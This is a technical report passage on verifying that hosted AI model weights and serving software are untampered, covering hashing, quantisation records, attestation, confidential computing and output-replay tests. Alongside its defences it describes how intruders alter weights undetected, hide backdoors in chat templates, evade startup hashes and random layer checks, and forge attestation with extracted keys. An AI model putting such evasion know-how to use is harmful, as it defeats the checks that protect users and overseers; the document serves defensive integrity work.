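Signing and hashing speeds vary widely. In a 2024 benchmark, Sigstore took 12.2 seconds to sign a 14-gigabyte model. At that rate, an 810-gigabyte model would take about 12 minutes. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) needed up to 26 seconds to hash a model with 1.6 billion parameters on an ordinary processor. If each parameter took four bytes, the 810-gigabyte model would take nearly an hour at that speed. Gan and Ghodsi then moved the hashing onto the AI chips and made it up to 269 times faster. The objection that checking takes too long is therefore weak for a daily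 check of stored weights. It is stronger for a check every time a server loads the model, which Gan and Ghodsi want because insiders can tamper with files at any time. They cite an intern who sabotaged models inside ByteDance.

If the 810-gigabyte model is split into 162 shards of 5 gigabytes each, and the manifest combines their hashes in a Merkle tree, as a tamper-evident log does with its entries, an investigator can find which shard was altered. A single hash of the whole model would show only that something had changed. The investigator compares the two hashes below the root with their reference values, follows the one that differs, and repeats this at each level, reaching the altered shard in at most eight steps. Checking a single suspicious shard requires hashing only its 5 gigabytes, which takes 2.5 seconds, and combining the result with up to eight stored hashes.

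With 162 shards, comparing two complete lists of hashes would be as easy as using a tree. A tree is more useful when there are many small pieces. Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts AI models, describes dividing 140 gigabytes of weights into 4-kilobyte blocks covered by one 32-byte root. The 405-billion-parameter model would have about 200 million blocks of that size. Their hashes would take up more than 6 gigabytes, but an investigator could locate a change to within a few thousand weights.

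### Legitimate changes that alter every hash

Providers often have good reasons to change every file in a release. They may reshard the weights (divide them among a different number of files) or convert them to another file format. All the file hashes then change even though the weights are the same.

Hashing each tensor separately lets an investigator compare weights after resharding, when all the file hashes can differ but every tensor hash still matches. The provider computes each hash from the tensor's name, shape, number format and values in a fixed order, regardless of which file holds the tensor. If the serving software joins several tensors into one, the investigator has to separate them before comparing hashes.

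Quantisation is harder because it changes the values. It stores each weight in fewer bits, for example four instead of 16, so that the model needs less memory. No hash of the original weights can match the result. The provider therefore needs a signed record of the transformation, containing:

- the digest of the weights that went in
- the program that did the work, including its version and how someone built it
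- the settings, including the number format chosen for each tensor
- the digest of any calibration data, which some methods use to decide which weights need the most precision
- the digest of the weights that came out
- who ran the transformation and who approved it

An investigator can then trace the stored file back to the developer's signed copy. The developer's signature covers the 16-bit weights, the record links their digest to the digest of the quantised weights, and that second digest should match the file in the provider's storage. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, point out that every such change to the weights, including fine-tuning (further training on new examples), requires new hashes and a new signature. The extra work adds up for a provider that serves dozens of variants.

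#### Can anyone check the record?

A signed record is still only a claim by whoever signed it. An employee could quantise the genuine weights, alter the resulting file and sign a record that lists the altered file's digest as the output. To detect this, someone else has to repeat the quantisation and check whether it produces exactly the same file.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, investigated how often outsiders could verify published model files. Of the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories for GGUF, a file format for models that people run on their own computers, 198 had usable files. None of these fully recorded how the publisher had built the quantising program, such as the compiler and type of processor, and only 19 gave the program's version. Outsiders could verify none of the 198 under the strict standard that a publisher must disclose every input,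 although the original weights and any calibration data were available for up to 148.

These details matter because some compilers merge a multiplication and an addition into one operation, which rounds once instead of twice. This small difference can change the scale the program picks for a block of weights, and so the stored bytes. In a trial with eight files from four models, Liu and Tsai could reproduce only one from the publisher's description. After matching the arithmetic setting and copying each tensor's number format from the published file, they reproduced seven of the eight exactly on x86 processors.

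Liu and Tsai recomputed one model's calibration file from the same text, and none of its 186 sets of values exactly matched the original. Quantising with the new file changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. A provider should therefore keep the calibration file itself, not just the text it came from.

The trial covered files that publishers had quantised on ordinary processors. Hosted services often quantise on AI chips, which Liu and Tsai did not test and whose output may be harder to reproduce. However, a provider that quantises its own models can record every input as it does so. It can also turn off the merged operations. In Liu and Tsai's main test, turning them off made the output identical on both types of processor, with no measurable loss of quality.

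### Bills of materials

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a model, such as its base model, datasets and licences. It helps when a problem started with a supplier, whereas a manifest helps a provider find out whether its files have changed. For example, if someone discovers that a public dataset was poisoned, a provider with complete bills of materials can quickly find every model that depends on it.

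Few AI bills of materials are complete. For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) automatically generated bills for 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100. Every bill had the basic identifying fields, but only 39% named any dataset, and only 211 had a meaningful description of the model. The generating tool may have caused some of the gaps, since nearly every model scored the same 40% for metadata, which would be unlikely if publishers' habits were the main cause.

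The AIBOM format seems adequate. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) reports a trial at a large software company, where the proposed fields covered everything on the developers' internal checklists. It is difficult to get publishers to fill in those fields, so a provider that wants to trace a poisoned dataset will often have to ask the developer directly.

### Computing the delta

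After an intrusion, the investigator should compare copies of the affected disks with the reference copy, using a clean machine and tools that the intruder could not have touched. Kim and Spafford made Tripwire self-contained for this reason. If the provider has no reference copy from before the intrusion, the backups and training checkpoints that Staeves and colleagues list may still show the system's earlier state.

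The comparison should produce a list of differences, each matched against the provider's record of approvals. An invented example might look like this:

| Part | Difference | Approval on record? | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Three tensors changed in shard 87 | No | Measure the change; find who wrote the file |
| Serving image | New digest | Yes, for a security update | Rebuild it from source and compare |
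| System prompt | Two sentences added | Yes | None |
| Service account | New permission to write to the weight store | No | Find who granted it and what the account did |
| Scheduled tasks | One new task, which runs nightly | No | Keep a copy, then disable it |

The new permission and the nightly task are as important as the weights, because either could let the intruder make the same change again. A hash of the model files would reveal neither, so the provider needs to export its accounts, permissions, keys and scheduled tasks regularly and store the exports with the other reference records.

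Comparing a system with its signed reference copy does not reveal theft, because copying a password or signing key leaves the original unchanged. The investigator has to look for signs of stolen credentials in the access logs instead.

#### Which weights changed, and by how much

For each tensor, the investigator can subtract the old weights from the new ones:

D = W_after − W_before

Useful measurements include the share of nonzero entries in D, the largest entry, and the relative size of the change, ‖D‖ / ‖W_before‖. Here ‖ ‖ means a tensor's size, calculated as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If a tensor had only two weights, 3 and 4, its size would be 5. Changing the 4 to 4.5 would give D a size of 0.5, a 10% change.

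The pattern of changes to the weights can suggest how someone made them. Fine-tuning the whole model usually changes most tensors slightly. Merging in a typical adapter adds a low-rank matrix to each affected weight matrix, meaning that every row of the added matrix is a combination of a few basic rows, for example 16. Rounding blurs this pattern but often leaves it recognisable. These measurements require both sets of weights and do not show how the changes affect the model's behaviour.

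If the provider kept the exact file it deployed, any difference needs an explanation. Comparison is much harder if the provider kept only the 16-bit original and has to quantise it again, because a different computer may produce slightly different weights. Liu and Tsai measured these differences for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Two untampered builds differed in 0.22% of the weights, typically by about 0.014 standard deviations. Tampering that moved a weight's stored four-bit code by one step typically changed the weight by about 0.27 standard deviations, nearly 20 times as much.

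Statistical tests could therefore catch widespread tampering, but about two million small, scattered edits could still go undetected among the legitimate differences. A targeted attack was harder to catch. Liu and Tsai made tiny changes to the weights for a single token, and the model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". None of their three tests detected the edit, though comparison with an exact digest would have. So a provider should keep a digest of every file it serves as well as of the original.

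#### Linking differences to events

Comparing the system with its signed reference copy shows what changed but not who changed it, so the investigator has to look in the logs for an event that explains each difference. Edwards, McCullough and colleagues (2022), in *On Exploring the Sub-domain of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Model Forensics*, imagine a hospital system that suddenly starts giving bad advice about surgery. One of their hypotheses is that someone has replaced the model, in which case the system logs might contain a simple download command. If the investigator finds a changed file but no event that explains it, either the logs are incomplete or the intruder used a route that nobody has found yet.

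Comparing the system with its signed reference copies also misses anything the intruder changed and then restored. Regular checks reduce this risk, and a log of writes to the weight store can record changes to the weights between checks.

### Restoring the service

The provider can use the delta to decide what to replace. The safest course is to build new servers from the reference copy, check every signature on a clean machine, and reopen the service only after closing the intruder's route in. Repairing the old servers one difference at a time is riskier, because the delta misses changes in any part that nobody compared.

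The provider should replace credentials before the new servers go live, and from a machine that the intruder never reached. Otherwise the intruder could use an old credential to alter the new servers or read the new credentials. The provider should replace every credential that was present on an affected machine, whether or not the logs show that anyone read it. If the affected machines could use the signing key, the provider also needs a new signing key and has to tell customers to stop trusting the old one.

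Reloading the model also leaves stored outputs in place. Some services save answers to common questions to avoid running the model again. The provider should delete any answers the altered model produced, or customers will keep receiving them.

#### Finding the users who were served

The provider then has to find out who received answers from the altered system. The affected period begins no earlier than the last check that matched. If the provider hashes its stored weights once a day and has no other records, it has to assume the change came right after that check, which could add almost 24 hours to the period. Records of which weights each server loaded can narrow the start time to the minute.

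They can also reduce the number of customers the provider has to notify. Suppose a service with 40 servers handles 10 million requests a day, spread evenly, and three of the servers ran altered weights for 30 hours. The service answered 12.5 million requests in that time, but the affected servers handled only about 940,000 of them. If the request log includes the server and the weights digest for each answer, the provider can notify only the customers who received answers from those servers, rather than having to warn everyone.

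### How the method itself can fail

#### Stolen signing keys

A thief with the developer's signing key can sign an altered model, and every customer's check will pass. It can be hard to find out when and how a key was stolen, as Microsoft found in 2023. Sigstore's short-lived certificates reduce the danger because a stolen key soon becomes useless. A thief could take over the developer's account instead, but each signature would then appear in the public log. The developer would have to watch the log to notice a release it never made, and could then use the recorded times to separate earlier signatures from suspect ones. A developer that signs with an ordinary key and publishes no log lacks this protection.

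An intruder may not need the signing key. An older release with a known weakness still has a valid signature, so the intruder could reinstall it. The provider therefore has to check both that a model's signature is valid and that the model is the currently approved version.

#### A compromised build system

If an intruder controls the machine that quantises or packages the model, the provider will sign the altered output. In an attack discovered in 2020, intruders inserted malicious code into an update while the software company SolarWinds was building it, and the company signed the update with its own key. CoSAI cites the case as an example of leaked signing keys, but better protection for the key would not have prevented the attack.

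The best defence is for a second team to repeat the build on separate machines and compare the results. Liu and Tsai suggest that independent parties do this for quantised models and record their findings in a public log. Repeating the build can work for quantising and packaging, but rarely for training, which involves random choices and takes far too much computing to repeat. For trained weights, CoSAI recommends signing as soon as training ends and again at publication, so that tampering between the two signings can be detected.

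#### A manifest that leaves something out

A perfect match verifies only what the manifest lists. Liu and Tsai point to earlier research in which attackers hid a backdoor in a model's chat template, the file that formats conversations, without changing the weights. A manifest that lists only the weights would miss that change, and one that lists only files would miss system prompts kept in a database, as McKinsey's were.

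A checker that examines only the files listed in the manifest will miss a new file that an intruder adds for the serving software to load instead. The checker should therefore reject any unlisted file, except those exempted deliberately. In December 2025, for example, the developer ralphbean (2025) proposed that OMS signatures ignore certain attestation files by default, so that companies could add new records about a model without invalidating its original signature. The ignored files would then need their own signatures.

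A provider can look for such gaps before an intruder does. On a test system, it can alter one part at a time, such as a single weight or the system prompt, and see whether the check detects each change.

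## Attesting what is loaded and running

Even if the weights file in storage is correct, the AI chips may have different weights in memory. An intruder who controls a server's software can also make it report the expected digest regardless of what it has loaded. Attestation therefore relies on hardware that the intruder cannot reprogram. This hardware records what the machine starts and signs the record.

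### Measured boot, step by step

A computer starts in stages. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before handing over control:

1. Code built into the hardware hashes the firmware, records the hash and starts the firmware.
2. The firmware hashes and starts the bootloader, a small program that loads the operating system.
3. The bootloader hashes and starts the operating system.
4. The operating system hashes and starts the serving program.

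The hashes, called measurements, go into a register in the processor or in a separate security chip. Software cannot write a value of its choice there. It can only ask the hardware to extend the register:

R_new = H(R_old, measurement)

The register starts at a fixed value R_0. Measuring the firmware gives R_1 = H(R_0, m_1), and measuring the bootloader gives R_2 = H(R_1, m_2). If an intruder has replaced the bootloader, the firmware hashes the replacement before running it, so the register already holds R′_2 = H(R_1, m′_2) when the intruder's code takes control. That code can add further measurements, but nobody knows a practical way to find one that leads from R′_2 back to an expected value. Restarting the machine resets the register, but it also restarts the measuring.

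A register holds only one hash. The hardware usually lacks room for all the measurements, Red Hat explains, so the machine keeps the full list in ordinary memory. As with a hash-chained log, an edit to that list is detectable because the value recalculated from it no longer matches the register.

To obtain a report, a customer or auditor sends the machine a fresh random number, known as a challenge. The hardware signs the number and the register value with a private key that should never leave the chip. The customer or auditor checks the signature, the random number and the manufacturer's certificate for the key, then compares the measurements with the expected values from the signed reference copy. The challenge prevents an intruder from replaying a report that the machine produced before the break-in.

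This comparison is easy for the early stages, which always run in the same order. Later programs may start in a different order, so the register's final value can vary even when nothing is wrong. Edgeless Systems, which sells confidential-computing software, therefore uses a policy program to check the list entry by entry. Such a policy can approve particular file hashes or reject versions with known flaws (Imamura, *Attestable Audit*, 2026).

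The customer also needs to know that the machine described in the report is the one answering its prompts. Otherwise an intruder could forward the challenge to an unaltered server and send the prompts to an altered one. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of the technology, describes a 64-byte field in the signed report that the server can fill. The server creates a new key pair for the encrypted connection and puts a hash of the public key in that field. The customer can then confirm that the connection ends inside the attested machine.

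### Confidential machines and the weights they load

A confidential virtual machine stops whoever controls the physical server from reading or changing the virtual machine's memory, which ordinary measured boot does not do. The processor encrypts that memory, keeps the host's software out of it and measures the virtual machine's initial contents at launch.

AI models also need protection on the accelerators, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how NVIDIA's chips provide it. The chip starts in a confidential mode, encrypts its traffic with the processor and the other chips, and produces its own attestation report. It releases the session keys only after the report passes its checks. A customer therefore has to verify two reports, one from the processor and one from the accelerator.

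Neither report automatically identifies the model, because the weights are usually loaded after launch. In Imamura's solution, the serving program hashes the weights as it loads them and adds the digest *h* to the evidence, for example by extending a register to H(R_old, h). The customer trusts the digest because the hardware has measured the program that computed it. This works best if the serving program is open source, so that outsiders can confirm it hashes the weights it actually uses.

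A loader could still undermine the check if it hashes the file in storage and then reads it again to load it, because an intruder can swap the file between the two reads. The loader should hash the copy in protected memory and load that same copy. Some loaders also rearrange or quantise weights on the way to the accelerator. The digest then covers only the weights that entered the loader, and the customer has to trust the measured code to have converted them correctly.

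Customers of a closed model cannot compute its expected digest. They can see whether the reported digest has changed, but they depend on the developer to say which model it belongs to. Imamura proposes that a separate attested program run agreed tests on the secret weights and sign the scores together with the digest. The prototype does this only for small Python programs, not models. A developer could also run many tests and publish only the flattering results, so customers would need to specify the tests in advance.

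### A service that user devices can refuse

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a large service built on these ideas. The service, introduced in 2024, answers requests too demanding for the model on a user's phone or computer. Apple publishes the measurements of all the server software in an append-only public log. Before sending a request, the user's device checks the attestation of the available servers and encrypts the request only for those whose measurements match a release in the log.

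An intruder could install altered software on a server, but devices would refuse to send requests to that server. To make devices accept it, Apple would have to publish the altered software, which would give outside researchers a copy to examine. This check is much stronger than one the provider runs internally. If Prime Intellect's customers had used software that refused unknown weights, the altered DeepSeek model could not have answered their requests, as it did for 53 hours.

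Apple's privacy rules also limit what investigators could find after a break-in. The servers have no general-purpose logging, they delete each request after answering it, and a restart makes any data they have written unreadable. Much of the remaining evidence is in the public log and on users' devices, which keep records of the server software they used. An intruder in the data centre cannot edit those records.

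In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) tested the system from outside. They confirmed that Apple's devices use the published protocol, but outsiders cannot rebuild the server programs from source and compare them with the published versions. The live service skipped some documented checks on the tokens that authorise requests. It accepted the same "one-time" token between two and five times. It also accepted another kind of token after the researchers had erased its signature, although the published source code checks for that signature.

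These flaws concern access to the service, not the integrity of the model. But they show that outsiders can know exactly which program is running and still be wrong about what it does. Dittmar and colleagues checked whether the model had changed during their tests by repeating some of their questions and comparing the answers.

#### Other services in 2025 and 2026

In June 2026, Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, where it runs larger models that Apple built with technology from Google's Gemini. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, these servers combine Intel's confidential virtual machines, NVIDIA's accelerators and Google's Titan security chip. Apple still approves all the software and lets the public inspect it. Apple said it would phase in all the protections over the summer.

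Google has a similar service for its Gemini models. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) says that Google publishes digests of its server programs before they handle any traffic, and that users' devices connect only to servers holding a key that Google issues after attestation. However, Google compares the measurements with internal reference values. As of November 2025, an outside auditor had reviewed the design, but Google was still only planning to let outsiders inspect the attestation evidence, so users had to trust Google to make the comparison correctly.

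Some model developers offer or plan related services for businesses. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a product that runs models in confidential virtual machines and uses an Intel service to verify them. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* reports that the company is researching and building such technology. Both emphasise keeping data or weights secret. Customers who want evidence of integrity should ask whether the attestation report includes a digest of the weights, since a server can keep prompts secret while running the wrong model.

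Customers can attest their own side of the connection without the provider's help. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) tested an attested gateway that passed 30 live requests to a model with the identifier "gpt-5.5". The gateway can prove what it sent and received. But the identifier came from the provider, so the evidence does not show which weights produced the answers.

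#### What the protection costs

How much confidential mode slows a model depends heavily on the software. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek (2025) found that NVIDIA's H100 chips produced 4–8% less text per second in confidential mode, with a smaller loss for larger batches and longer inputs. Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai measured losses of 1–3% on the newer B200 chips after careful tuning, but 30–40% with some standard software.

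Much of the avoidable slowdown in confidential mode comes from the commands that the processor sends to the accelerator, each of which takes about 12 microseconds longer. In one test, the serving program sent about 185 commands for each step of text generation, which added about 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5. Combining the commands into larger groups removes most of the delay.

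Loading a model is also slower, because the processor has to encrypt the weights on their way to the accelerators. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.5 gigabytes a second instead of 51.6. At those speeds, an 810-gigabyte model divided among eight accelerators would take about 29 seconds to transfer instead of two, if all eight load at once. They did not measure attestation, but in the gateway experiment the attestation check took less than 5 milliseconds in 95% of sessions. Performance is therefore a weak reason for a provider to refuse, as long as it can tune its software.

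### Model version attestation

A report about a server does not by itself show what produced a particular answer. Dehghantanha and Homayoun consider model version attestation to be the missing capability. It would add a verifiable, timestamped link from the answer to the exact model, settings, retrieved data and serving context that produced it. Without that link, an investigator who tests the model after an incident has to assume that the provider has not changed it since.

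Several pieces of this already exist, but usually separately.

| What to link | What exists | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Serving software | Signed measurements from commercial hardware | Access to the code, if it is private |
| Weights | A measured program can hash them at loading | A public reference digest for closed models |
| System prompt and settings | A server can hash them into its signed report | Routine disclosure to customers |
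| Retrieval state | Ordinary logs and snapshots | A signed link to each answer |
| Output | Experimental designs | Tests on real hosted models |
| Time | A fresh challenge shows that a report is recent | An outside record of when it was made |

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes signing the digests of the model, the inputs and a fixed system prompt together with the output. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) reports a small experiment in which a security chip signed the digest of an agent's result, a fresh challenge and the state of the machine. An attacker could not replace the result without invalidating the signature. But the agent's record was synthetic, and the experiment used a made-up digest instead of one from a real model.

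A provider could combine these methods without asking the hardware for a new report for every answer. The attested server would create a signing key *K* and put the hash of its public half in one hardware report. It would then sign a short record for each answer:

s = Sign_K(h_weights, h_settings, h_context, h_output, time)

Here h_context is the digest of everything the model received, including retrieved documents, so the record covers the part of the retrieval store that affected this answer. The customer keeps the record and the hardware report, and the provider adds the digests of both to a tamper-evident log with outside witnesses. The witnesses are necessary because the server's clock could be wrong or an intruder could have reset it.

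Such a record shows that the attested server issued this output, but not that the model would give it again. Many services choose each token partly at random, so an investigator who reruns the same prompt may get a different answer. The signature also does not prove that the server calculated correctly. Cryptographic proofs of inference are meant to show that the calculation was correct without relying on trusted hardware.

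### Changes after the measurement

A launch report describes a machine at startup, but the machine may then run for weeks. If an intruder later exploits a flaw in the serving program, the launch measurement stays the same. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* hashes the weights once, at startup, and reuses the digest for every answer. If someone later altered the weights in memory, the signed records would still carry the original digest.

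NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* acknowledges that confidential computing does not protect against vulnerable serving code inside the virtual machine or a malicious software image from the model's supplier. Apple reduces the danger by leaving remote shells out of its servers and preventing the servers from loading new code while running. That makes an intruder's work harder, but weights are data rather than code, so a flaw in an approved program could still let someone overwrite them.

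The provider can hash the weights again while they are in use. Hashing an 810-gigabyte model would take about 12 seconds at the best speed Gan and Ghodsi achieved on AI chips, if their method worked equally well at that size. The hashing code must be separate from the serving program.

#### Bit flips in memory

Weights can also change without any program writing to them. Electrical faults and radiation occasionally flip bits in memory, and researchers have shown that attackers can cause these flips on some hardware.

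The effect depends on which bit changes. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format for weights, flipping the lowest bit of 0.5 changes it to about 0.504, which will rarely matter. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which can make the model's output meaningless. Random damage is therefore likely to be either harmless or obvious. An attacker who could choose the bits might instead aim for a model that works normally except on one kind of request.

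Flipping bits in the loaded weights leaves the stored file correct, so a startup hash would miss the change and a restart would remove the evidence. Error-correcting memory is the first defence, since it repairs most single flips and detects many larger errors. The provider should keep its error counts because an unexplained rise could indicate an attack. Repeatedly hashing the loaded weights would catch flips that the memory misses. Asad and Grunseid write that confidential hardware also detects tampering with a virtual machine's memory, but they studied performance and did not test this protection.

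#### Checking a few layers at a time

A provider could check random parts of a model instead of repeatedly hashing all of it. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method of this kind for phones and similar devices, where the manufacturer wants to stop resellers from replacing its model. Before shipping the device, the manufacturer slightly adjusts the weights so that each layer produces a secret signature in response to stored test inputs. While the model runs, a protected part of the device copies randomly chosen layers and checks their signatures. If a check fails or the expected copy does not arrive in time, the device stops the model.

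If an attacker alters *t* of a model's *L* layers and each round checks *k* of them, the probability of escaping *r* rounds is:

P(escape) = [C(L − t, k) / C(L, k)]^r

If an attacker alters four of a model's 36 layers and the verifier checks four layers each round, the attacker has a 61% chance of escaping one round but only about a 0.7% chance of escaping ten. With a check every 100 tokens, ten rounds take 1,000 tokens. A smaller change is harder to catch. An attacker who alters a single layer has a 31% chance of escaping ten rounds and about a one in 130,000 chance of escaping 100.

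In tests on models with 1 billion to 15 billion parameters, the checks added an average of 8–9% to the time per token. They detected layers that Zhang and colleagues had fine-tuned. But the decoded signature might not change after small edits to a few weights, which would change an exact hash.

The method also assumes that the attacker does not control the operating system. That is hard to accept in a cloud, where the agents at Hugging Face gained full control of a production server. A cloud version would need to read accelerator memory using a program that the attacker could not reach. It could then check randomly chosen tensors against the tensor hashes in the signed manifest, without changing the weights.

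### Physical attacks and the vendors' replies

All these checks depend on the hardware's signing key staying secret. In October 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack in which an attacker observes the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. Imamura reports that the attack can extract attestation keys with equipment costing less than $1,000. Anyone with such a key can sign false reports that look genuine.

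WireTap and Battering RAM, two attacks disclosed shortly before TEE.fail, worked only on an older type of memory. TEE.fail works on the newer DDR5 memory and affects current confidential virtual machines from both Intel and AMD. The researchers, quoted by SecurityWeek, say it also breaks NVIDIA's accelerator attestation because that relies on the virtual machines.

The vendors have not promised a fix. Intel (2025) said the research did not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. NVIDIA's threat model also excludes physical attacks.

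Physical attacks on processors remain a risk even when the data centre is well guarded, because an ordinary check shows only that a genuine processor signed the report, not that the processor belongs to the provider. An intruder who can reach the provider's servers only over the internet could extract a key from a machine bought elsewhere and use it to sign reports for an altered server. Apple's extended system addresses this with a public ledger of the Google hardware in its fleet. For the parts that could leak users' data, it also requires evidence from hardware from at least two independent vendors.

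As with a stolen signing key, the theft of these keys also devalues old reports, except those that an outside witness recorded before the theft. When a vendor repairs a flaw it accepts responsibility for, it may revoke the certificates for the affected version, and stored reports from that version will then fail an ordinary check. Investigators should therefore save the certificates and revocation lists with each report to show what was valid at the time.

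### Trusting the manufacturer

Even if nobody steals a key, customers have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which could issue a certificate to a false device or ship hardware that reports the wrong measurements. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) argues that attestation gives users of Apple's original system only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, argues more broadly that cloud providers operate much of the hardware and software, which users can neither control nor verify.

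How useful attestation is as evidence depends on whom the investigator suspects. A provider that rents out Intel and NVIDIA hardware cannot normally forge those companies' signatures, so their attestation reports are useful evidence even against the provider. If one company makes the chips, runs the servers and trains the model, its attestation can still expose an outside intruder or an employee without access to the signing keys. But a regulator who suspects the company would be relying on the company's own signature. Requiring a second vendor's signature would help if that vendor's hardware independently measures the same software.

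## Testing outputs against a trusted model or an earlier baseline

A checker can also examine a model's answers, which doesn't require trusting a chip manufacturer's signature. Someone with a trusted copy of the weights can run a logged request through that copy and compare the result with the logged answer. Someone without the weights can send the service the same questions every day and watch for changes. Both approaches are difficult because an unaltered model often gives different answers to the same question.

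### Why the same request can give different text

Some of the variation is deliberate. The serving software usually picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token, so a repeated request should get the same answer.

A model can give different answers to the same request even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes sending a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. The model gave 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Each token becomes part of the input for the next,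 so answers usually stay different once they diverge.

The differences start with rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 leaves 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. The order of the additions therefore affects the result, and a language model performs billions of them for each token.

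Thinking Machines Lab found that identical prompts can get different answers, even when the model always picks the most likely token, mainly because servers process requests in batches. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service, and the software splits long sums differently for different batch sizes, so other customers' traffic changes the rounding in the calculations behind one customer's answer. These changes matter only when two tokens are almost equally likely, but a long answer contains many such points. A chip that repeats the same multiplication on the same data gets exactly the same result, so the common explanation, that its many cores finish their work in an unpredictable order, is not the main cause.

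Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant calculations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers then matched. In a speed test on a smaller model, an early version took 42 seconds to answer 1,000 requests, compared with 26 seconds for the unmodified calculations. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the serving program SGLang has since adopted the method.

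If a provider runs its service so that the same input always produces the same output, an investigator's work is much easier, because even a single token that differs on a rerun needs an explanation. But the investigator has to use the same software and the same type of chip. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or version of the chips can also alter answers, especially in models that reason at length before answering. Investigators with different equipment need a test that tolerates rounding differences.

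### Replaying an answer with the same random numbers

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a test, called Token-DiFR. It relies on the fact that software generates its random choices from a starting number called a seed, so anyone with the seed can reproduce them.

For each possible next token *i*, the model computes a score ℓ_i, known as a logit. Many serving programs then add noise g_i, which they draw from a distribution named after the mathematician Emil Gumbel, and scale the noise by the temperature *T*:

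z_i = ℓ_i + T·g_i

The program picks the token with the highest total. This gives each token the same chance of selection as sampling directly from the model's probabilities.

A checker needs the trusted weights and a log of the prompt, the answer, the sampling settings and the seed. The check then works as follows:

1. The checker feeds the prompt and the whole recorded answer into the trusted model in one pass. This is typically three to five times faster than generating the answer again.
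2. The model produces its logits for every position, based on the recorded tokens before it. An early difference therefore does not spoil the later comparisons.
3. The checker recreates the noise from the seed and finds the token that it would have picked at each position.
4. It measures the gap between the total for its own choice and the total for the recorded token.

Suppose that at one position the checker's totals are 5.2 for "Queens", 5.1 for "New" and 1.2 for "Boston". If the recorded token is "Queens", the gap is 0. If it is "New", the gap is 0.1, which a rounding difference could easily explain. If it is "Boston", the gap is 4.0, which is much harder to explain.

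Even a very large gap at one position proves little. Serving programs often exclude unlikely tokens before picking one, and rounding can move a token across the cut-off. In honest runs of one Llama model, the checker's cut-off excluded the recorded token about four times in 10,000. Karvonen and colleagues therefore cap each gap and average the capped gaps over many tokens. They set the alarm threshold by running the correct model on trusted machines and measuring how high the average gets.

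#### What the test detects

Karvonen and colleagues tried the method on three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using 2,000 prompts. When the provider used the right weights and seed, it and the checker usually agreed on more than 98% of tokens. For the largest model, agreement fell to 97% when the provider used an older type of chip than the checker, and to 95% when it used different serving software.

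A changed model can also agree most of the time. Copies quantised to four bits still matched on 92–93% of tokens, so detecting the change takes evidence from many tokens. The table shows how quickly that evidence built up for the largest model, with honest runs from two types of chip. Each figure is the chance that a sample of altered output scores higher than a sample of honest output, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

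| What the provider changed | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Quantised the weights to four bits | 0.999 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stored intermediate results in eight bits | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The low figures for temperature come from the mixed hardware. Honest runs on the older chips had about the same average gap as runs that stored intermediate results in eight bits, so a threshold loose enough to accept the honest runs also let small changes through. When both sides used the same chips and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the change in temperature. A provider should therefore log the chip type and software version used for each answer, and keep a matching machine for checks.

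The method of combining the gaps also matters. In another test, the software picked at random between the model's top two choices for 1% of tokens. Averaging the gaps could not distinguish this fault from legitimate variation on mixed hardware, but a rule that counted only the most extreme gaps detected it perfectly at 10,000 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues recommend running several such rules together because each is better at detecting a different kind of fault.

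A simpler test without seeds would average how improbable the recorded tokens are under the trusted model, but it is easy to fool. When Karvonen and colleagues lowered a quantised model's temperature until its average matched the original's, this test did little better than chance, while Token-DiFR still detected the change.

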